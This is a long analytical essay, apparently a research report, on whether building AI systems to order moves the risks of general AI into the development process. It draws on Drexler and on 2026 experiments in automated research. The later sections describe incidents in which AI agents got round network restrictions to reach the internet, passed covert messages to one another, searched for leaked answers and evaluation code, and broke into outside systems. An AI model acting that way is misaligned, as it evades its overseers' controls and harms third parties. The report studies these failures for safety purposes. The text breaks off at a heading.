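$A$ and $B$ are grids with only eight rows each. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536. Developers normally find $A$ and $B$ by training on examples of the task. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce them in one step from a written description of the task. They trained this network on 479 language tasks, then tested it on ten benchmarks it had not trained on, using its output to adapt a general model with seven billion parameters.

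| Method | Average score on the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| General model alone | 55.8 |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0 |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 66.3 |
| Adapter generated from the description | 67.7 |

Without any examples from the client, the generated adapters beat prompting by about seven points. But a single adapter used for every task came within 1.4 points of them, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than from tailoring. Adapters that developers trained on each task's own data did better on average. The training tasks included no programming, so the two programming benchmarks are the best test of how the method handles unfamiliar work. On one, a generated adapter scored 51.9 and a prompt with the task description scored 41.6. On the other, the scores were 39.2 and 39.0.

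The method also depends on a good description of the task. In the experiment, a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions. When Charakorn and colleagues tested an earlier version of the network with descriptions from other tasks, the average score fell from more than 72 to about 51, below the general model's score with no adapter. A client who describes the wrong job can therefore end up with a worse system than she started with. In one example, the request "solve this task please" produced an adapter that got an arithmetic problem wrong, while two fuller descriptions produced adapters that got it right.

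*SHINE* (2026) argues that these adapters mostly change a model's style or bring out abilities it already has. Its own network makes an adapter from a whole document, including facts that are new to the model or contradict what it learned. The small language would need something like this, because a general model can't bring out a vocabulary it has never learned. According to *vSFT* (2026), other researchers have since generated adapters from collections of program code and from agents' skills. *vSFT* uses the technique to update an agent in response to a supervisor's comments, much as a health official might correct a translator's drafts.

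### Orders to repair a known fault

A client may want a change to an existing system. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this case with Anthropic's Claude models as the researchers. It covered ten alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours such as agreeing with a user's false belief, lying under pressure or revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could see the score.

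For each benchmark, the program calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is

$$\sqrt[3]{f_1 f_2 f_3}$$

A method that closes 40, 50 and 5 per cent of the gaps on three benchmarks scores about 22 per cent, because the score is the geometric mean. The ordinary average would be about 32 per cent. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved, and it fails outright if it clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

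For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, whether the results generalised depended on how people had written the order. They did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to devise methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. At roughly $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five costs about $128 for that time, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher at $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the graphics processors or of choosing and checking the benchmarks.

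The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and no results to learn from, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it benefits from luck as well as learning. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas. In another comparison, which avoids this problem, agents started from the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin on these failures.

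In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished version scored 65 per cent on an audit that covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to repair. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples, but the unfinished version had already received some alignment training.

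These repairs depend on someone having described and measured the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks that are too vague to score and hard for people to supervise, and warns that automated research on them could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. In the on-demand test, the client would accept a system that did not meet her needs, and the order would count as a success.

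### Orders that pose an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The questions had no scoring program, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. One question was about the characters, or personas, that language models can adopt, and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on its own computation, a separate allowance for graphics processors, and web access. The goal was a paper good enough for a leading conference.

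The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. Most of the colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People intervened three times: to repair a bug in the scaffold, to add a day to the deadline and to ask for a more readable draft. The researchers who wrote the original papers then rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

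Both agents began with ideas similar to the authors' early ones but dropped them after small tests. The personas agent had planned to spend about 40 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and decided to write a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called its reasoning "a huge leap". Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In a repeat of the detector experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same weaknesses.

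The study is small and covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They could not test Anthropic's strongest models, because the company restricts Fable 5's abilities in AI research. Their instructions required agents to write a paper, so an agent that found nothing could not simply report that.

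Conferences also require originality, whereas the health service only needs a translator that works. The detector question is closer to an ordinary order, since it describes a tool that somebody wants and leaves the method open. The agent's failure on this question counts directly against the research layer of Drexler's process. The agent argued that the tool was impossible, but its evidence was too weak for a client to rely on.

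### What people had filled in

| Experiment | Who chose the task | Who wrote the measure of success | What did the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Chan and colleagues, from past competitions | The competitions' organisers | General language models in scaffolds |
| PostTrainBench | Rank and colleagues | The makers of existing benchmarks, two of which Rank and colleagues adapted | General language models in scaffolds |
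| Text-to-LoRA | Charakorn and colleagues | The makers of existing benchmarks | A small network that can only produce adapters |
| Alignment repairs | Chen and colleagues | The makers of public benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues selected and combined | Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 5 in the larger trial |
| Open research questions | The authors of the two papers | The same authors, as reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol in the repeat |

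None of the systems in the table was built for a client who needed it. The builder was a general model in every case except Text-to-LoRA, and there a general model wrote the descriptions and the adapters were added to another. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a process made only of narrow parts could do. They show how a general model performs in a limited role, working for a fixed time on one order.

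The evidence is strongest for adapting existing models. An agent can improve a small model within a day, for tens of dollars and without human help, by finding data and training the model on it. This works best if public data exist and the agent can measure its own progress. Laboratories also report such work on their own models, but without the controls of an outside test. None of the experiments covers a task with as little data as the small language has.

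Evidence of invention is much weaker. Chen and colleagues' agents used one family of methods, taken from published research, in 98 per cent of their attempts to fix the first fault on the list, agreeing with a user's false belief. In TrainExplorer's comparison, an ordinary agent changed its training strategy only 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for agents with the library. Settling early did little harm in the alignment repairs, where the variety of an agent team's ideas had no clear connection with its score, but far more in the open research questions. This is probably because the literature already contained a good method for many of the alignment failures, and the agents could tell from half-hourly scores whether they had found it. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judging model rated as novel, the scores stayed about as high, but results on a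 broader audit were better for one failure and worse for another.

The experiments barely test whether a process can find out what a client needs. PostTrainBench's agents received the name of the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues' agents received a definition of each fault. Text-to-LoRA starts from a description but can't ask the client what she meant. In the experiment on open research questions, the authors were experts in the subject and wrote the questions themselves, so the agents had unusually good clients. Nobody tested whether an agent would notice that people were missing their vaccinations because the clinic opened only on market day.

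The full test would need little computation. A hundred adaptations would cost about $3,500 at the price of the Gemma run. If each client spent four hours describing her task, answering questions and judging the result, the clients' time would cost $60,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers.

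## Whether the risks of generality move to the development process

An AI agent that can teach a small model to write programs for about $35 could probably also teach one to write convincing fake letters from a bank. According to the relocation claim, the same worry applies to every kind of harmful system, so a development process that can build any system has the dangers people used to attribute to a generally intelligent machine.

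### Two premises and a conclusion

The argument for the claim runs as follows:

1. A general system is dangerous because it can be competent in fields that nobody planned for.
2. A development process that builds any system to order can reach the same fields.
3. The danger therefore lies in the process, and with anyone who can place orders.

These premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. A general agent may also run for years, pursue its own goal and act without being asked. If those features contribute to the danger, a development process without them could have the same reach and be less dangerous. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from reach alone.

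### Whether reach makes a system dangerous

The first premise is right that a general model is harder to test and safeguard than a narrow one. Testers can check a chess program by having it play chess. With a general model, they have to think of a harmful ability before they can look for it, so they may miss some. Safeguards that block particular tasks can also miss harmful tasks that nobody thought of.

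A system doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, though. One that only designed viruses would be far more dangerous than a general assistant that knew as much biology as a schoolchild. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, because it would make dangerous technologies much easier to create. In his example, a system with no ambitions of its own could cause a catastrophe if a member of a doomsday cult asked it to design a deadly virus and help release it.

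Nielsen doubts that refusals would hold for long. The knowledge people want for medicine is close to the knowledge they would need for weapons, and armies and open-source groups will disagree with companies about where to draw the line. He accepts that his worry is about scientific ingenuity being used destructively, and so is not specific to AI. But AI might quickly make discoveries that would otherwise have taken centuries, and its users would need much less expertise.

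If he is right, generality adds to the danger by making it harder to know what to guard. A laboratory with one system for designing viruses and another for translating leaflets can restrict access to the first alone. If a single system does both, the laboratory has to restrict the translator too, or let people use the system and try to recognise harmful requests. A development process poses much the same problem, because its staff have to recognise harmful orders.

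### Whether the process can reach as far

What a development process can build depends on its time and money, and some harmful systems are much easier to build than others. Software for breaking into computers is relatively easy, because an agent can tell whether each attempt has worked. A system for provoking a war is much harder, because its builders can't practise. The shortage of examples that makes the small language hard would also make some harmful systems hard to build.

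This difficulty doesn't reliably favour harmless orders. Alexander reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries AI will be better at meeting objective targets, such as clicks on a website, than vague ones, such as giving its users something of real value. The experiments on building to order are consistent with this, since the agents did well when they had a score to raise and badly on open research questions. A process with this bias would be more useful to a company that wants clicks than to a health service that wants people to be well informed.

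A general agent may have abilities its developers never intended, and might use them before they find out. A development process that builds systems to order has no virus-designing system until a client asks for one, so at least one person planned for that ability, and investigators may be able to trace the order. But many processes are now built around a general model, which already has abilities nobody ordered and could do harm with them while its developers are still training or testing it.

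### Who supplies the goals

The older argument about AGI agents also depends on their goals. An agent with almost any open-ended goal has a reason to gain resources, improve itself and stop people from switching it off, because each of these helps it reach the goal. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals. Drexler replies that a system with a bounded task has no use for them. For example, a system translating leaflets would finish later if it also tried to acquire more computers.

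He adds that organisations using AI services would naturally pursue those same goals. A company wants to make money year after year, and it can order a service for each step. The client supplies the lasting goal that the services lack. This better supports the claim that the risks move to the people who order services than the claim that they move to the development process itself.

Services that write plans are a harder case. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking such a service for a plan to cure cancer. The plan might include deceiving anyone who would object, even though the service had only a bounded task. Shah agreed that dangerous subgoals could turn up "one level up", in the plan. He thought they would be easier to deal with there, partly because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out.

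Dai pointed out that people might skip this step. Somebody who wanted an agent quickly could have the service write its plans for machines instead of people, connect it to a system that carries out plans, and give that system internet access. Shah thought the combined system would still differ from the classic AGI agent, because nobody would have trained it as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, and its aim would depend on what people asked for. This difference is real but offers little protection against a client who asks for something open-ended.

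### Drexler's account of the risks

Drexler would accept much of this argument. Drexler gives one section of his report the title "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and describes five:

- People could use the services to build dangerous general agents.
- Criminals and other bad actors could do more harm.
- Applications with a legitimate purpose could still threaten jobs, privacy or military security.
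- Companies could make products that people find addictive and that harm them.
- Services that interact could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

The first follows from his definition, because a comprehensive range of services includes the service of building an agent whose goals conflict with human ones. He therefore says that services would lower the barriers to AGI, and that they "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling it. He also writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". He sees AGI as a possible branch from the path of automated development, and thinks that people who want to avoid AGI need to understand better what makes a system dangerous.

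He treats the fifth as a problem for engineers. Stable parts with narrow tasks can still combine into a fully general mechanism, and some combinations may behave unexpectedly. He expects developers to notice and avoid these combinations, perhaps with help from AI tools that examine a design before anyone builds it. He argues that this is easier than confining an agent that rewrites itself and may be working against its developers. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that developers are trying to avoid trouble. The case he finds particularly difficult is that of people who deliberately build adaptive, open-ended agents, such as one that maximises money.

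His main answer to such agents is defence. Before they appear, people could use advanced services to run contests between simulated attackers and defenders, under conditions that favour the attackers. They could then deploy the winning defences, watch for anyone gathering the physical means for an attack, and intervene when necessary. With these preparations, people might live safely alongside agents that don't share their values. He admits that the sketch raises more questions than he can answer, including who would run the surveillance.

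Dai asked why there would be time to prepare, since somebody might order an agent as soon as the services were good enough to build one. Shah replied that Drexler probably expects such an agent to be little more capable than the services combined, so it couldn't take over quickly. Dai answered that the special defences would then be unnecessary, since ordinary policing and military defence would be enough. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler was relying on fairly responsible organisations developing broad services well before anyone else could build an equally powerful AI. He found this plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

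Drexler is more confident in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He now describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", and says that its main product is the capacity to design, build and adapt complex systems at scale. He still lists human misuse and deceptive behaviour by AI systems among the real risks, but calls them problems of engineering and governance. He argues that these dangers don't follow inevitably from capability. If he is right, people can address them, but the claim that the risks move to the development process would be false only if people actually did so.

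### Sorting the risks

The dangers of generality don't all behave the same way, but the relocation claim combines them into a single danger that is either in the agent or in the development process.

| Risk | What happens to it when generality lies in the process |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the capacity to make a harmful system | It moves: a harmful order takes the place of a harmful instruction |
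| Someone steals the capacity | It moves: the thief gains the means to build many systems |
| A few people control the capacity | It moves: they decide which orders to accept |
| A system develops unexpected abilities after release | It shrinks if products stay fixed between upgrades |
| A system pursues lasting goals of its own | It shrinks, but a client can still order such a system |
| A fault turns up in many products at once | It is new, because the products look independent |
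| Services that each work properly do harm together | It is new, because no single service is at fault |

A thief who steals the small-language translator can translate one language. If she steals the process that built it, she can make systems that the owners would have refused to build. A stolen general agent would be just as useful to her. A whole process is harder to steal because it includes engineers, computers and working habits, but she may need only a copy of the foundation model and a few tools for adapting it.

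The risk of a few people gaining control can also move to the development process. Drexler expects the capacity for AI research to spread widely, but he also describes how it could become concentrated. If each improvement in a company's private tools helps it make the next one, its lead over everyone else could grow quickly. He uses Bostrom's term "superpower" for an ability in which one party far exceeds the rest of the world combined. A development process that is a superpower when only one company has it could be an ordinary, if impressive, capability when many do.

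Drexler's later essay gives a reason the leaders might choose to share. Suppose AI made the world's resources a thousand times larger, and each doubling of someone's resources were worth the same to them. Going from half of today's total to half of the enlarged total would be about ten doublings. Going from 50 to 90 per cent of the enlarged total would be less than one more, so it would make little sense to risk the first gain for the second. Drexler acknowledges that this addresses the motive for seizing resources but not security, since a rival can use its share to attack. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored.

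Critics sometimes underrate the reasons to expect some risks to shrink. Developers can test a fixed translation system before release and expect the released copy to be identical. They can also test its parts separately. Drexler notes that a component is easier to judge alone than inside an agent that might have a reason to deceive its testers. Shah adds that training tends to remove odd strategies, such as breaking out of a restricted computer, because a system's first clumsy attempts would not help it with its task. This argument is weaker for a product that starts as a general model, because the model may already know how to carry out such strategies.

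Orders also take time, and people can refuse them. If a product takes three months to build, the staff have three months to consider what the client wants it for, whereas an agent that can already do the job may need only a one-sentence instruction. And if each product stops when its job is done, no system has years to accumulate money and allies. These protections last only as long as people keep products fixed, leave time for review and turn down orders for agents that run indefinitely.

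The new risks come from products that look separate but share a foundation model. Suppose a thousand clients each have a product with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten products fail each year. If the products all share a flaw in one foundation model, and that flaw has a 1 per cent chance of coming to light each year, then all thousand fail together about one year in a hundred and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared flaw could stop every clinic in a country at once.

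A shared flaw also weakens Drexler's proposal to have independent services check one another. Suppose three reviewing services each miss 20 per cent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8 per cent of the faults. But if they are adapted from one model, and a quarter of each service's misses come from a blind spot in that model, all three miss more than 5 per cent. A single general agent would have blind spots too, but its owner would be less likely to treat its judgment as three independent checks.

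Services can also do harm when none of them is faulty. In the health service's vaccination programme, one service might order 95 per cent as many doses as the clinics used the month before, to avoid waste. Another might invite only enough people to use 95 per cent of the stock, so that nobody makes a wasted journey. Both would meet their targets every month. If everyone invited came, the programme would go from a thousand vaccinations a month to about 290 a month within a year.

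This example is simple enough for a clerk to notice. Drexler is concerned about combinations that behave more like an agent, and he observes that there is no sharp boundary between reactive behaviour shaped by blind selection and deliberate pursuit of a goal. If clients keep renewing services whose behaviour makes them hard to replace, the surviving services will be hard to replace, whether or not anyone designed them that way.

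### Two worlds of equal capability

Two imaginary worlds have equally capable AI. In one, a single general agent does all the work and has a lasting goal that its makers gave it. In the other, an open workshop builds a separate system for each order, and each system does its job and stops. In both worlds, AI could design the same viruses and vaccines and do the same translation.

If nobody wants to do harm, the workshop looks much safer than the agent. A mistake in one of the workshop's systems would usually affect one job, whereas a mistake in the agent's goal would affect everything it did, and the agent might be able to prevent a correction and have a reason to. The relocation claim is weakest here, because most of the accidental danger in the first world comes from the agent's unity and persistence, which the workshop doesn't have.

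Suppose one client in ten thousand wants to do harm and would order something seriously dangerous, and the workshop's reviewers miss 2 per cent of such orders. A client whose order is caught can reword it and try again, with the same 2 per cent chance of success each time.

| Who may order | Dangerous clients expected | Successful if each tries once | Successful if each tries fifty times |
|---|---|---|---|
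| 100 approved organisations | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| 1 million members of the public | 100 | 2 | 64 |

With these invented figures, opening the workshop to the public multiplies the expected number of harmful systems by ten thousand. Allowing unlimited attempts matters almost as much as poor reviewing, so a workshop whose reviewers share a record of refused orders would be much safer than one that treats every order as new. However, approved organisations may be better at getting dangerous work past reviewers, and a government department could also be the dangerous client.

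The same table would apply to the general agent if its makers let a million people give it instructions. Misuse depends on who has access and how well requests are checked, and very little on whether one system or many do the work. The relocation claim is right that the development process carries this risk, but the risk does not come mainly from dividing the work among many systems.

A reviewer may also see only part of what a client is doing. Someone could order a planner from one department, a persuasive writer from another and a tool for managing bank accounts from a third, each with an innocent explanation. Dai said that it would be hard to limit access to the lower-level services, and Shah agreed. McCluskey suggested that Drexler would restrict access to powerful planning services. McCluskey thought that combining a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem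 prover didn't sound dangerous, but he wanted more assurance than he could get from a few minutes of looking for risks. If the client used a single agent instead, that agent would receive all the instructions and have at least a chance of connecting them.

Filling orders faster gives the workshop less time to stop misuse, but it also gets defences to victims sooner. Suppose the staff take two weeks to realise that a client intends to commit fraud. If an order takes three months, they can cancel it. If it takes an afternoon, the fraudster has had the system for nearly two weeks. Now suppose the system cheats a thousand people a day and a bank takes two weeks to notice. If the workshop delivers a detector three months later, there are 104,000 victims, compared with 15,000 if it delivers one the next day. Fast orders are therefore better for defence against harm that builds up gradually, but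 worse when the first use does irreversible damage.

Drexler proposes separating basic research, which produces general techniques and need not affect the world directly, from applications, which affect it directly. Research could run at full speed with little human involvement, while people review each application before release and guide it as a normal part of finding out what the client wants. This works if the developer keeps the techniques private. Once other people can get them, the developer no longer controls how they are applied.

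Copying the workshop creates that problem. With ten workshops, a dangerous client can try each one. If each workshop's reviewers miss 2 per cent of such orders, and their mistakes are independent, she has about an 18 per cent chance of success. A regulator could require every workshop to meet the same standard and share its refusals. But if one of the ten has no reviewers, she only needs to find that one, however careful the others are. Copying does reduce the risk that a few people control the capacity, so the choice of how many workshops to have should take both risks into account.

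### When the model's weights are public

Something close to this already happens with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can run it without asking the developer and fine-tune it for a new task. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the numbers of open-weight models and of organisations making them have both grown faster than their closed equivalents. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models.

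Scientists have quickly taken up open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that each use only one family of language models. The share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in 2026, while the share using Qwen, a mostly open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 22 per cent in 2026. These figures measure use, not how many people adapt the models, but anyone who uses a downloaded copy could adapt it.

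The copies are not far behind the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the closed leaders less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), published in October, gives a common rule of thumb of six months to a year. The gap has narrowed since 2024, when the research organisation Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports no sign that the closed leaders are pulling away.

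With a lag of that length, a closed laboratory that refuses a dangerous order delays the client by perhaps six months to a year. After that, a client with enough computing power can try to build the same thing from an open model that has caught up. A laboratory could use the delay to prepare defences, which is one possible answer to Dai's question about where Drexler's period of preparation would come from. But that is a short time to build worldwide security services, and the lag doesn't protect against dangerous clients the laboratory has already accepted.

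The lag may be longer for development capacity than for benchmark scores. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* describes open models as less useful in practice for general work in theoretical physics, and the same may be true of research on new AI methods. The owner of an open model also needs processors, training data and some way to tell whether an adaptation works. Open weights mainly spread the adaptation layer of the development process, where agents also have the best record, and spread the research layer much less.

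Adaptation is enough to remove safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could fine-tune an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking dangerous pathogens. Once a system's weights are released, then, others can undo any limit on its role, unless the system lacks the underlying ability. The small-language translator would be fairly safe to release if its builders had trained it from scratch on leaflets. If they had fine-tuned a foundation model, anyone could download the translator and try to turn it back into something broader.

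Developers can't recall open weights either. Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but people who already have a copy can keep sharing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers who build an open model into their own products inherit its flaws. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish an update, which users may not install.

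The health service would still have good reasons to want open weights. It could adapt a model to the small language without persuading a distant company that the project was worthwhile, and run it on its own computers so that no patient's details left the province. Open models are also cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI help with programming costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, a Chinese one. Small clients can get things built only because access to development capacity is wide, and no one has found a way to give them that access without also giving it to everyone else.

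### Services first, agents later

Scott Alexander and Richard Ngo both think that services are safer than general agents, but doubt that people will stop at services. In his *Book Review*, Alexander describes Drexler as more worried about people misusing AI than about rogue systems, and hopeful that ordinary institutions, or well-meaning people with equally good services, can deal with misuse. Alexander finds most of this sensible. But he notes that a system that only advises a person will achieve less than an agent that acts on its own, and he expects this difference to create pressure to build the agent. He does not reach a firm conclusion.

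A development process that can produce AI services on request reduces the incentive to build a general agent, because clients can get most of the benefits from separate services. It also makes a general agent easier to build, because clients can request one as they would any other service. Drexler's argument is about the incentive. But some clients want what only a lasting, unsupervised agent would give them, such as a system that keeps making money while they sleep, and the ease of building one matters a great deal to them.

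In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo says he thinks a superintelligence made of services is significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. But he expects people to build unified agents eventually, and he expects these to overtake the services because they will have a more efficient internal structure and will work harder at improving themselves. He doesn't trust global coordination to prevent this. He therefore advises technical safety researchers to concentrate on agents, though he is less sure of this than of his other claims.

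He supports the advice with arithmetic. Reducing a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. He meant the numbers only as an illustration, and the result depends on them. If the risk from services were 10 per cent, reducing it by nine tenths would remove 9 points and reverse the priorities. Misuse makes it hard to be confident that the risk from services is as small as 5 per cent, especially when model weights are openly available.

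The calculation also treats the two risks as separate, although Drexler's services include building dangerous agents. Suppose half of the 50 per cent risk comes from agents that somebody orders from a workshop. Reviewers who stopped a fifth of those orders would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, as much as the technical research does in Ngo's example. They could do this without knowing how to make an agent safe, as long as clients couldn't take their orders to a copy of the workshop that had no reviewers.

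## Harm that starts during development

Reviewers who refuse dangerous orders can stop only the harm that begins with an order. Harm can also begin before any client receives a product, while the development process is running experiments and training and testing models. Drexler argued in 2019 that the research part of this work could be isolated from the outside world, however fast it ran. Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence about whether laboratories do isolate it.

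### Why Drexler expected research to be insulated

Drexler was responding to the worry that, if laboratories are racing, the one that takes people out of AI research may move fastest, and safety may suffer. He separates basic research from applications. The results of basic research feed back into more basic research, but application development lies outside this loop, so the loop "need not have direct effects on the world". He adds that people who ask whether human involvement slows AI down are asking about basic research, while people who ask about danger usually mean applications.

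He also distinguishes three ways people can be involved. Participation means acting inside the loop, which can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching information flow, resource use and the abilities of finished components, so that somebody can step in.

Suppose research tools run twenty-minute experiments to find a way to train translation systems on a few hundred sentences. If a person takes two hours to approve each experiment, the research runs at a seventh of its full speed. If she instead chooses the problem, monitors the experiments and tests the best method on a real language once a month, her work doesn't delay the experiments. Drexler concludes that basic research can run at full speed while people keep the roles that matter for safety.

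Two of his other arguments support this one. Developers select research components for performance, and off-task activity makes them less efficient, so he expects selection to work against it. He also expects AI systems to be able to monitor one another, because deceptive collusion among them would require "peculiar and fragile preconditions".

"Need not" makes this a claim about what is possible, and an insulated laboratory probably is possible. Whether real laboratories are insulated depends on whether their experiments have a route to the outside, whether the systems in them look for one, and how quickly anyone notices.

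### The incidents of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, but outside researchers also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could redact non-public information.

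They did not investigate the earlier events in training, so the account of those events relies on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident during research, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers a later training run.

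| Stage | Date in 2026 | System | Effect | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | May to early July | Unreleased OpenAI research models | Agents reached the internet, exchanged messages and brought down an internal service | OpenAI |
| Research | Disclosed July 20 | OpenAI model built for long tasks | Published a result that it had instructions to keep inside the company | OpenAI |
| Testing | From April, disclosed July 30 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Anthropic |
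| Testing | July 8 to 19 | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI research model, also GPT-5.6 Sol | Break-in at Hugging Face, then administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| Training | September 20 | OpenAI model, not named | Questions sent to a public chatbot | Business Standard |

### During training

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models by reinforcement learning. Many of the training environments gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate. But on May 12, an agent left a note on an internal service that supplied software, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet, and agents used the same service to tell one another how to do it. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests.

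A team at OpenAI had seen some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with the failure in July didn't know about the message board or realise what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the company's technical report as describing several missed warnings. Somebody was monitoring, in Drexler's sense, but what they saw did not lead anyone in authority to intervene.

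OpenAI's later analysis weakens Drexler's argument about selection. During one training run, agents looked more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of other training, in which agents were meant to work as a team.

Straying from the task can improve a score, as an invented example shows. An agent solves 30 per cent of its tasks honestly. If it spends some of its effort looking for leaked answers, it solves only 28 per cent honestly, but it finds answers to 5 per cent of the other tasks. Its total is

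$$28 + 0.72 \times 5 = 31.6 \text{ per cent}$$

Selection favours searching for leaked answers whenever the search finds them for more than about 2.8 per cent of the tasks the agent can't solve. If a task is impossible, honest work scores nothing, so even a tiny chance of cheating successfully raises the expected score. Drexler's argument holds only when the score measures what the developers want. Otherwise, training rewards the search for leaked answers as if it were part of the task.

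The September 20 run does not fit this explanation, because OpenAI says that its reward signal already penalised the behaviour. Business Standard reports that the agent had to identify the author of a blog post using clues and a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to get the answer from a public benchmark that it thought the question came from. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and tested it by asking an outside chatbot for the capital of France. After the chatbot answered correctly, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

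A penalty can make a behaviour rarer over the course of training, but the training program can only penalise an agent for something it has already done. That doesn't matter when the agent gives a wrong answer, but when its action affects somebody else's computer, the penalty comes too late to prevent any harm.

This harm was trivial. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. People were unsure whether the run should have stopped, so they didn't stop it by hand until about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. OpenAI abandoned training that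 model and paused much of its other work on its most capable models.

### During research

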